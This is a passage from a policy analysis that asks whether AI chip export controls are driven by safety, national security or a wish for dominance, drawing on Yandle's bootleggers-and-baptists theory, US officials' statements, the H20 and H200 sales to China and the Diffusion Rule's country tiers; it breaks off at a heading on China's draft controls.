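| Motive | Belief before the sale | Probability of the sale | Belief after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 33% | 0.1 | 10% |
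| National security | 33% | 0.3 | 30% |
| Dominance | 33% | 0.6 | 60% |

Each final figure is the starting belief times the probability of the sale, divided by the total for all three rows. Safety ends slightly lower than before, and dominance falls from 86% to 60%. If a security-minded government were as willing to sell as one seeking dominance, dominance and national security would each end at 46%, with safety at 8%. The sale would then be good evidence against safety but no evidence for dominance over national security. Many accusations leave out the national security motive. Showing that a chip rule does little to prevent accidents does not show that it exists to preserve a lead, because the rule may be there to weaken a rival's army, a purpose American export law openly allows.

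### Bootleggers and Baptists

Governments and companies rarely act from one motive. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), a survey of research on how imperfect information leads to conflict, notes that Thucydides attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to "fear, honour, and interest". Liu Shaoshan, the robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, complained to the Global Times that the September essay puts AI safety, national security, industrial competition and commercial interests into one framework, but most large policies mix motives in the same way.

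The best-known account of such mixtures comes from the American economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 he joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations. To his surprise, companies did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared that he would get rid of them. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they object to drinking, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they remove the legal competition for a day.

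Yandle returned to the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), arguing that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups. The Baptists make a public case that politicians can repeat to voters, and the bootleggers pay for the politics out of their expected profits.

The theory offers a way to look for commercial influence without knowing anyone's private motives. Yandle treats the details of a rule as clues, because bootleggers care about them. Bootleggers want a ban on Sunday *sales* but would never support a ban on Sunday *drinking*, because they would lose their customers. In 1977 Congress required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even at plants that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did mining interests in the eastern United States, whose coal was high in sulphur. A simple limit on pollution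 would have let power companies switch to cleaner western coal instead.

A rule can have a genuine moral purpose even if a company profits from it. When the government protected the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s, it put more than five million acres of federal forest out of loggers' reach. Timber prices soared, and although the timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, its quarterly earnings rose 81% to $86.6 million.

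Yandle thinks states can be bootleggers too. During the talks on the Kyoto climate protocol, the European Union resisted a trading scheme that would have let American firms meet their targets cheaply by paying for cuts elsewhere. Yandle doubted that Kyoto would reduce total emissions, and concluded that Europe wanted to raise its rival's costs.

The comparison with AI has been popular for years among opponents of regulation. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the American investor Marc Andreessen called people who warn of AI catastrophe "Baptists" and those who exploit the panic "Bootleggers". The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory more charitably. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and that their alliances with industry need not be cynical, since some people in a company may share their worries. But it objects that the resulting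 rules still burden small firms most.

The roles are harder to assign for chip controls. People who fear losing control of AI are plausible Baptists, and American AI developers, whose Chinese competitors get fewer chips, are plausible bootleggers. Yet Nvidia, the company with the most chips to sell, loses business under the controls and has lobbied against them. Anthropic fills both roles, since it makes the moral argument for the controls and competes with the companies they hold back. A sincere belief and a commercial interest can lead the same person to the same recommendation, and that person may not know which had more influence.

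The public reason for a restriction can change while the interests behind it stay the same. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a paper from George Washington University, applies Yandle's theory to several American administrations and finds that the winning moral argument varies widely between them. The paper concerns regulation in general, but if the same holds for AI, a government's choice between the words "safety", "security" and "leadership" may depend partly on what its supporters like to hear.

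### Governments with several minds

Treating a state as one person with one motive is a simplification, as disputes over export controls show. Phenomenal World (2025) describes how the American Commerce Department blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, until the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded the president to drop the ban. Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it went without them. People who had spent years planning how to use the chip supply chain against China were appalled. The decision to allow the sales reflected which side had won an argument in Washington rather than a single American motive.

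Officials in one government may support the same measure for different reasons. Aaronson lists several reasons for policies that distort trade in AI: pressure from business leaders who want weaker foreign competitors, a wish to push another government to change its behaviour, a belief that only domestic suppliers can guarantee local control of data, and national security. Aaronson also thinks policies can discriminate against foreigners without anyone directly intending it.

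Regulators also have reasons of their own. Yandle suggested in 1983 that they try to minimise the consequences of their mistakes, the expense of enforcement and the displeasure of legislators. A simple rule for everyone requires fewer judgements that could go wrong. A crude chip threshold may therefore look like an attempt to hurt competitors when an official mainly wanted a number that a customs officer could check.

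A rule's purpose can also drift after the rule takes effect. Gupta and Reddie point out that when the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule in 2025, it cited burdens on American industry and harm to diplomatic relations but did not address the dangers the rule was supposed to limit. They blame the lack of a definition of weaponization. Because no one had specified what the controls had to prevent, officials did not have to show that relaxing them was now safe, and the debate became a negotiation over competitiveness.

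This weakens the Bayesian example. The 0.1 probability assigned to a sale under a safety motive has to include the chance that officials who care about safety object and lose. That chance may be well above one in ten in a government where a single company's chief executive can reverse a decision. An observer can still learn from a sale, but mostly about who holds power in the government and what is likely to happen the next time officials disagree.

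### The argument that a lead makes everyone safer

Some people say openly that they want a lead for the sake of safety. Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, released on 14 May 2026, makes this argument in full. It recommends that the United States and its allies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in the most capable models.

The argument is that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models quickly and skip careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large American lead would remove much of that pressure and give democracies time to set rules. Anthropic also expects China to cooperate more readily in talks on AI safety when the United States is well ahead.

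The argument also holds only if the leader is the more careful party, and Anthropic gives some evidence for this. In the government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. None of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Many of them also publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove any safeguards.

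A lead gives companies time to test their models. With an 18-month lead, American companies could spend six months testing a model and still be a year ahead, but with a three-month lead, the same tests would leave them three months behind. On this view, a chip ban is a safety measure because it lengthens the lead, even though it involves no testing and prevents no particular accident.

The objection is that if a lead counts as a means to safety, efforts to gain or keep one can't show which motive is behind them. Someone who wanted dominance for its own sake would also restrict chips, close loopholes and win foreign markets. These acts fit both motives about equally well, so they give an observer little reason to favor either explanation. An observer could tell the motives apart only if the leader gave up some of its lead, by delaying a profitable model or sharing something valuable. Anthropic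 recommends closing gaps in the chip controls, stopping distillation and promoting exports of American AI, all of which extend or preserve the lead rather than give any of it up. In its better scenario for 2028, the lead is still growing.

Anthropic could answer that a growing American lead doesn't prove carelessness, since chip controls may slow China more than testing slows American companies. When Amodei proposed slowing down in September, he partly explained what the extra time would be for. He wrote that another year or two would be valuable now because current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn how AI goes wrong by studying them. He still expected companies to keep their commercial advantage, so his proposal doesn't show whether they would be careful if it meant losing that advantage.

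The paper also openly states the aim of having American AI underpin the world economy and the hope that an overwhelming lead will deter aggression. By the definitions used here, it combines safety, national security and dominance motives, and a reader can't tell which of them Anthropic would give up last.

Several critics attack the argument without questioning anyone's sincerity. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that removing safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance. A government that abolishes testing to get ahead would gain time but have no safety testing to use it for. Anthropic wants more oversight, so the criticism applies less to the company than to politicians who might follow its advice on staying ahead but not on oversight.

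Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's version. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, yet he assumes that the leading country will be able to use its lead. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, Bauschard asks, why assume that the United States will still control it? A defender could reply that the lead is valuable because it allows time to solve the problem of control, but that is true only if the companies stop to solve it.

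*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical essay, says that Amodei ignores the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another, which arms itself in response. It also says that hostility to China makes this cycle more likely. If China responds to chip controls by spending more and testing less, the controls may make the race more dangerous even while they lengthen the American lead. The size of this effect is unknown, but the argument for a lead depends on its being small.

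The paper's reception in China suggests that the risk is real. It appeared while President Trump was visiting the country and Congress was debating chip exports, and The Decoder thought the timing was no coincidence. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, found it inexplicable. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), its staff reporters complained that Anthropic had recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue. Anthropic had endorsed dialogue with Chinese experts, but people can easily mistake an offer to talk for a demand if the talks would come after their side has fallen behind.

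### Whether motive matters

If motives are so hard to read, perhaps restrictions should be judged by their effects instead. On this view, a chip ban is good if it prevents a catastrophe and bad if it fails, whatever its supporters wanted. Logging limits could protect the spotted owl whether or not Weyerhaeuser cared about it. The R Street Institute reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite side, arguing that harmful rules do the same damage whether the people behind them are cynical or sincere. Karpf's objection to self-regulation likewise holds even if Amodei is sincere.

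Judging a measure by whether it works makes sense when everyone agrees on its purpose, but people disagree about what chip controls are for. Gupta and Reddie note that Ukraine's army uses AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. Controls on the best chips would do little to stop a rival from building weapons like these, though they might do very well at keeping the rival's chatbots a year behind. An evaluator has to know which result to look for, and critics dispute the official purpose.

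Excluded states have a more practical reason to care, because they must decide now how far to rely on a supplier whose future conduct they can't observe. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, says the American order of June 2026 and other recent shocks have created a strategic dilemma for every state without a frontier developer. It puts unstable supply, whether from government orders or market forces, at the centre of that dilemma.

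Suppose a country needs AI for its hospitals. Renting an American model would cost $100 million over ten years, and building a weaker national system would cost $250 million. If the supplier cut off access, the country would lose another $500 million. Renting saves $150 million, so it is the better choice as long as the chance of a cut-off is below 30%. Suppose also that a supplier state with a safety motive would cut the country off with a probability of 5%, and one with a dominance motive with a probability of 40%, perhaps once local firms began to compete. (These figures are illustrative too.) If the country thinks the two motives equally likely, the overall chance of a cut-off is 22.5%, and it should rent. If it has seen the supplier sell restricted chips to a rival and now thinks a safety motive only 14% likely, the chance rises to 35%, and it should build its own system.

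Yoder describes the same logic between great powers. A state that expects to become more vulnerable to another has to judge the other's goals early, while it can still protect itself. The other state's good behaviour today is weak evidence if it will soon face fewer constraints. Yoder writes about a declining power watching a rising one, but if AI widens America's lead as much as Amodei hopes, most of the world will be in the declining power's position. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher, made this kind of forecast when he asked, in the post Zhang translated, what society would become if Anthropic controlled the best AI *forever*.

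Forecasts based on motive are also limited because governments change. The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, less than a week before a new president took office, and his administration dropped it in May. Even a country that knew exactly why the rule was issued could have relied on that knowledge only until the change of government. A country that depends on a foreign supplier therefore needs to estimate both what the supplier's government wants and what would stop the next government from wanting something else.

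## What US officials have said and done about chip exports

In speeches, rules and answers to reporters, American officials have rarely called their chip policy a safety measure. Most give national security as the reason, and several have said openly that they want the US to stay ahead. In 2025 they twice agreed to allow sales to China of a chip they had been withholding, in return for a share of the money, and those decisions are better evidence of their motives than another ban would be.

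### The reasons officials gave

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech on 16 September 2022 that people on both sides still quote. He said the United States had long used a "sliding scale" for export controls, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. He thought this was no longer enough and wanted as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. Protecting technology was one of four policies in the speech, alongside investing in science and nurturing talent, according to CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*. In the passage on export controls, Sullivan named advantage as the goal and national security as the reason, and did not mention safety.

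Three weeks later the Commerce Department issued the first chip controls, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to modernise its armed forces, design nuclear weapons and missiles, and watch its own citizens. The military reasons are about national security. The surveillance reason comes closer to safety, since it concerns misuse that harms people, but the bureau meant deliberate repression by one government, not accidents or loss of control. The bureau also noted that China intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, which would concern anyone who wanted the lead, whatever their motive.

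The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which included its answers to 43 public comments. The new text mentioned "frontier AI", but the dangers it listed were again military: automatic target recognition, missile guidance, cyberattacks and faster decisions on the battlefield. The bureau replied only "BIS agrees" to a commenter who made a safety argument, that advanced AI could fall into the wrong hands and threaten the whole world if nobody monitored it.

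The bureau gave other commenters longer answers. One thought the controls contradicted America's support for free trade, and the bureau replied that it had not imposed them as "protective trade measures". Another quoted Sullivan and doubted that the United States could keep such a large lead while alienating its allies. The bureau replied that the controls were consistent with Sullivan's policy, and added that fast-moving technology could serve sensitive military purposes and human rights abuses. It did not say that it wanted only to weaken China's army, or that it had no interest in a lead as such.

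American law makes national security and technological leadership hard to separate. In the Export Control Reform Act, Congress declared that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. An official can therefore openly pursue a technological lead on national security grounds. Critics who argue that "security" conceals a wish for dominance have to account for this statute.

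The Trump White House was blunter. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, began by declaring that the United States was in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan described denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security. It also included some safety work, such as research on controlling AI systems and tests of whether frontier models could help people make biological weapons, but the White House did not give those dangers as the reason for keeping chips from China.

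Trump said on 13 September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he accepted a need for some regulation but blamed "negative forces" for warning of "things that won't happen". He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks, a brief form of the argument that a lead makes everyone safer. Nine days later he rejected "globalist" control of AI and promised to keep racing to become the undisputed leader, according to Datoc (2026), in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*. In these statements Trump argues for advantage and dismisses most safety warnings, so he is not using safety as a cover.

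### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the October 2023 rule stopped it from selling them better chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that the H20 needed a licence as well, and exports stopped, as Tom's Hardware reports. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the government gave a fairly specific national security reason, the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

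On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences after all. The chip had not changed since April, and officials published no new assessment of the supercomputer risk. Nine days after the announcement, the White House released its plan for denying computing power to adversaries.

Trump said in August that he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20% of the revenue and that Huang had talked him down to 15%. He also called the H20 obsolete.

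The government does not seem to have published any rule requiring this payment. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15% or more of the revenue but had issued no regulation requiring it. Such a regulation would have faced legal obstacles, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

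The deal also produced very little trade. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Even if the company had paid 15% on all of those sales, the government would have received $7.5 million.

### The H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip that scores nearly seven times as high as the H20 on the measure of processing performance in the bureau's rules. He wrote that the sales would be made under conditions that protected national security and that 25% would go to the United States. The benefits he listed were economic. The policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

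This time the government found a legal way to collect the money, through a 25% import tariff on chips that pass through the United States for testing. The tariff's performance thresholds match those in the export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The government imposed the tariff under a law on imports that threaten national security, so it treated the chips' entry into the United States as a security problem while accepting their export to China.

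The licensing terms appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January. An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to show, among other things, that:

- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have received for use at home;
- the sale will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equal or better chips for American users;
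- the sale breaks none of the rules against military use;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that barred organisations cannot use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory has confirmed the chips' performance.

The limits on volume and factory capacity protect America's advantage in computing. The bureau said it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, for example, Chinese customers could have up to 300,000, regardless of how they planned to use them. The rules on military use and customer screening serve national security. None of these rules address AI safety, since the laboratory tests the chip but nobody examines the models the buyer will train on it.

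A US export enforcement official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported. By May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chips, but none had been delivered, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

In November, a congressional committee revealed that the department had approved exports of 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says have links to the Chinese military. EconoTimes'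 *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so the records do not show deliveries.

Nvidia eventually sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, told investors, without giving a reason, that the shipments had stopped and that the company had no plans for more. Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and had not allowed about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong to go any further.

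### Where things stood in December 2026

Washington had begun to tighten its policy again by then. The rule on remote access to chips has been in force since 19 November. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced it, the agency said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Agencies don't normally say that others wrote their regulations, and the statement suggests that the Commerce Department had lost some control over chip policy.

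Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Commerce Department's export control bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In July, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the department had added no Chinese company to its export control list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. A trade agreement explains part of this leniency. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that October, Washington suspended a rule for a year that would have extended the Entity List to companies' affiliates, according to the congressional news site Legis1.

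On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first such acknowledgement. Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had obeyed the export rules.

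Huang's admission matters for judging the policy, because smugglers' customers don't promise to screen users or avoid military work. It does little to explain why officials restricted chips, and the senators' speeches are more useful for that. The hearing was titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called national security the one preeminent function of government, then described the AI race as a matter of preserving American "sovereignty and dominance for generations to come". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, wants much stricter regulation of AI, but she defended the chip controls on military grounds. She said that whatever people thought about regulation, no American wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States.

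### Whether a fee proves that the danger was not real

The obvious inference from the sales is that danger cannot have been the American government's real concern. If a chip were truly dangerous in Chinese hands, a government would refuse to allow its sale at any price, but the American government accepted 15% and then 25%.

The fee alone is weak evidence for this conclusion. Governments tax cigarettes and charge for gun licences but still consider cigarettes and guns dangerous. A fee shows that officials thought the remaining risk was worth accepting. To show that the risk never mattered to them, a critic needs evidence that the money changed the decision.

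There is some evidence that revenue motivated the approval of H20 sales. Trump said that payment was a condition of his approval, and the danger that officials had cited in April was the same in August. The case is less clear for the H200. The conditions that the bureau summarised in January don't include payment, but Trump did stress the money, saying in remarks quoted by Forkast that "we're going to be making 25% on the sale of those chips". Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for over $50 billion, so the government might have hoped for more than $12 billion. A 25% share of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia reported for its October quarter would be about $600 million. Either sum is small for a government that spends around $7 trillion a year, and neither would justify a serious military risk. So either officials thought the risk was small, or they allowed the sales for reasons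 other than revenue.

The list of approved buyers is better evidence than the fee. In 2023 the bureau presented its controls as a response to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between its companies and its armed forces. The bureau wrote that this policy made it much harder for American officials to identify sales that would serve only civilian purposes. In 2026 the same bureau approved sales to companies on the Pentagon's list, based on paperwork about customers and end uses. The January rule contains no explanation of how this paperwork can now separate civilian from military buyers if they were so hard to tell apart in 2023. Before the rule appeared, Meeks and Warren objected that the administration was about to approve the sales despite the chips' military potential, according to the Office of Congressional Representative Gregory Meeks (2025).

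Defenders of the sales reply that older chips carry less risk. Trump said of the H200 that "it's not the highest level, but it's a pretty good level", and he kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips off the Chinese market. Kessler argued that export controls should evolve with technology, which is a reasonable point because a fixed threshold would eventually cover ordinary laptops.

But the threshold has risen more than fourfold. The 2023 rule placed chips with a performance score of 4,800 or more in the class of "greatest national security and foreign policy concern", and the 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for scores up to 21,000. Raising the threshold makes sense only if the danger is relative. A government that cares about military balance can sell old chips as its own improve, because an army with last year's chips may be no threat to an army with this year's. A government worried about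 misuse would see it differently, because a chip that could train a model to help someone make a virus in 2023 can still do so in 2026, probably with less effort now that training methods have improved. The reply about older chips therefore works as a defense of the national security reason, but not of a safety reason. It also brings back the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected.

A different defence is that Chinese dependence on American chips is good for security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The reasoning is that developers who write software for Nvidia's chips will be slow to switch to those of Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. Huawei would then earn less and improve more slowly, and Washington could cut off China's supply in a crisis. Huang made the commercial version of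 the argument in April 2026, saying that to "concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States, as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

This argument explains why a government that fears China's army might still sell to China, but it has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the buyer's cooperation, and Beijing mostly has not cooperated. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had conceded before the January rule appeared that China was "rejecting" the H200. Second, the argument is as consistent with a dominance motive as with national security. Officials who speak of addiction, jobs and the "American technology ecosystem" sound as if they mainly want to keep customers, though keeping them would also preserve the power to cut them off later.

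Biden's officials wrote the 2022 and 2023 rules, while Trump's officials allowed the chip sales, so Trump's willingness to sell is not evidence that Sullivan was insincere three years earlier. But the change of president cannot explain the H20 reversal, because the same administration blocked the chip in April and released it by August. Washington was also divided over the H200 sales. Roll Call (2026) reported that in January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such exports, despite White House opposition.

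Trade bargaining may explain the reversals better than revenue or a new view of the danger. Washington dropped its controls on chip design software in July 2025 when China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets, and the H200 announcement followed a summit with Xi. Officials could bargain this way and still care about security, since American fighter jets and missiles also need those magnets. They may have judged that losing the magnets was worse than letting China have some chips. But once officials have traded away one security control, foreign governments have reason to ask whether they would trade away others.

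The sales undermine the claim that the Trump administration saw these chips as a grave military danger from the summer of 2025 onward. They don't show that officials were insincere when they imposed the original controls. They are also weak evidence about safety motives, because officials had not claimed to be restricting the chips for safety.

### What public words can prove

Sullivan said publicly that he wanted the largest possible lead, and Trump says he wants to win. These statements are good evidence that officials had these aims and were willing to admit them. For chips, the accusation that Washington hides a wish for advantage behind talk of safety is therefore mostly wrong, because officials seldom talk of safety and often talk of advantage. Critics have a stronger case when they argue that officials stretch "national security" to cover commercial goals.

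Statements are much worse evidence of how much each aim matters to officials, who choose their words for an audience. "Dominance" sounds threatening in Beijing but is popular in Senate hearings, and an official who privately worries about losing control of AI might talk about winning to get a budget. The bureau's lawyers write regulations with the courts in mind. They have to tie each rule to the purposes in the Export Control Reform Act, so they would write "national security" whether their superiors cared most about missiles, misuse or market share. The absence of safety from the stated reasons is therefore only modest evidence that nobody had it in mind.

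The bureau has also given much the same reason for opposite decisions. It cited American leadership in technology when it tightened the controls in 2023, and the need to maintain American "technological superiority" when it loosened them in January 2026. An observer therefore can't use that reason to predict whether the bureau will next block sales or allow them.

Specific statements are more useful than general ones because observers can compare them with later conduct. The supercomputer risk cited in April 2025 and the 2023 remark about civilian buyers were both specific, and the later sales are hard to reconcile with either. Officials may have had good explanations that they never published. In December 2025, Meeks and Warren demanded the information behind the H200 decision under a provision of the export control law. Kessler told Congress the following July that his department had supplied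 a confidential list of applications and their status. Such a list would show who applied and who got a licence, but not what the government's own analysts thought a Chinese buyer could do with the chips. Senators may be able to ask Lutnick about that on 17 December, and their committee has authorised a subpoena in case he refuses to appear.

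## Where the lines between countries are drawn

Officials choose their words for an audience, but a regulation also has to sort real buyers into those who get the technology and those who don't. Yandle read the details of American pollution rules as clues to who wanted them, and trade tribunals infer a rule's purpose from its design in a similar way. Five questions help to do the same for AI restrictions:

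1. Does the measure target the danger that officials claim? A rule against smuggling should fall hardest where smugglers operate.
2. Does it bind the restricting state's own firms? An accident at home does as much harm as one abroad.
3. Does it sort countries by risk or by alliance?
4. Can an excluded state qualify by meeting published conditions?
5. Does the measure expire, or does someone have to review it?

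An answer counts as evidence of a motive only if it is more likely under that motive than under another. Two measures are detailed enough to apply the questions to: the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, and the controls China proposed in October 2026.

### How the Diffusion Rule divided the world

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule as its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that the rule started with a licence requirement for advanced chips that covered every country. Exceptions then created three tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 allies in the top tier, including Australia, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, which were exempt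 from the restrictions. About 120 countries in the middle tier faced caps, and adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips.

The caps used the same performance score as the other chip rules. Each middle-tier country could import chips with a combined score of up to 790 million from 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large models, scores 15,824, so the cap allowed about 50,000 H100s. The American company xAI had already put 100,000 in a single data centre in Memphis. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its country's cap.

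Buyers in the middle tier had three ways around the cap:

- A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of the country's allowance.
- A company based in the middle tier could apply to become a "national" validated end user, a customer whose data centres Washington had approved in advance. By the end of 2027 it could have up to 320,000 H100s in a country.
- A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could become a "universal" validated end user and build almost anywhere outside the bottom tier. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top tier and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

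An American cloud company with a million chips would have had to keep 500,000 at home and another 250,000 at home or in allied countries. It could have spread the remaining 250,000 across middle-tier countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them, such as Brazil.

Approved data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the American government's strictest standard for cloud services that hold its unclassified data, or an equivalent. They also had to secure their buildings, vet their staff and report regularly on their chips.

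The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Companies from top-tier countries could move these weights within that tier, but most applications to send them elsewhere would have faced a presumption of denial. Developers remained free to publish their weights.

### What the tiers reveal

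Officials defended the rule by pointing to chip smuggling and the theft of model weights. Chinese buyers were getting banned chips through intermediaries in third countries, and a worldwide licence system would have shown where the chips went. Both dangers are real, and the security standards for data centres address them directly.

The caps fit the smuggling explanation less well. Reports of smuggling mostly concerned trading hubs in Asia and the Gulf, but Portugal and Switzerland had the same cap as Malaysia. So did India, with about 1.4 billion people, and Estonia, with about 1.4 million. A single cap for all these countries is an unlikely way to limit smuggling, but it might make sense as a way to stop any middle-tier country from training frontier models without American approval, because the number of chips needed for that doesn't depend on a country's population or its customs service.

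In its fact sheet for the rule, the White House also called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". That aim explains why the rule let American cloud companies expand in countries where local companies would soon have reached a cap.

American firms carried part of the burden. Nvidia stood to lose sales, and the cloud companies lost some choice about where to build. But the rule restricted only where they put chips and weights, so a company in Texas could train any model it liked. Biden's executive order had separately required American developers to report to the government on models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, which ended its reporting requirement, but the threshold stayed in the export rule for another four months.

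The top tier doesn't follow alliances exactly. It included neutral Ireland but not Poland, a NATO member that borders Russia and Ukraine. Ireland hosts large data centres for American companies. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, also in the top tier, supply chips or the machines that make them, and Washington needed those four for its controls on China. The list therefore seems to reflect where the AI industry already is more than alliances or risks, though officials may have had private assessments of each country's export enforcement. They published no scores that outsiders could check.

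Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, so a company could have needed an American licence to move its chips from Germany to Poland, even though both countries are in the EU's single market. The European Commission said on the day of the announcement that it was concerned, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland and China also objected, although the rule hardly changed China's position because it already couldn't buy the best chips.

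A company in the middle tier could qualify for more chips by meeting published conditions, which a government interested only in exclusion would have had less reason to offer. A country such as Poland could negotiate a larger allowance, but there was no published test it could meet to join the top tier. Companies that met every security standard would still have faced limits. A Polish company could have had no more than 320,000 chips, and an American company could have placed no more than 7% of its total in Poland.

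### Why the rule never took effect

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Comments closed on 15 May 2025, the same day exporters had to start complying with most of the rule. The rule had no expiry date.

On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that the bureau told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement. The bureau said the rule would have burdened American companies and undermined relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, where Nvidia announced it would supply 18,000 of its newest chips to a Saudi company. His administration preferred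 to negotiate with each country separately, and the rule hindered this by putting Saudi Arabia on the same footing as every other country in the middle tier.

The rescission ended a system that many countries found insulting but whose conditions they could read. Under separate deals, a country's access depends on what it can offer, and a poor country without oil money or a large market can offer little. The licence requirements that Washington imposed on five countries in November 2026 come closer to sorting countries by risk, since officials justified them by the danger that chips would be re-exported from there.

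### China's draft

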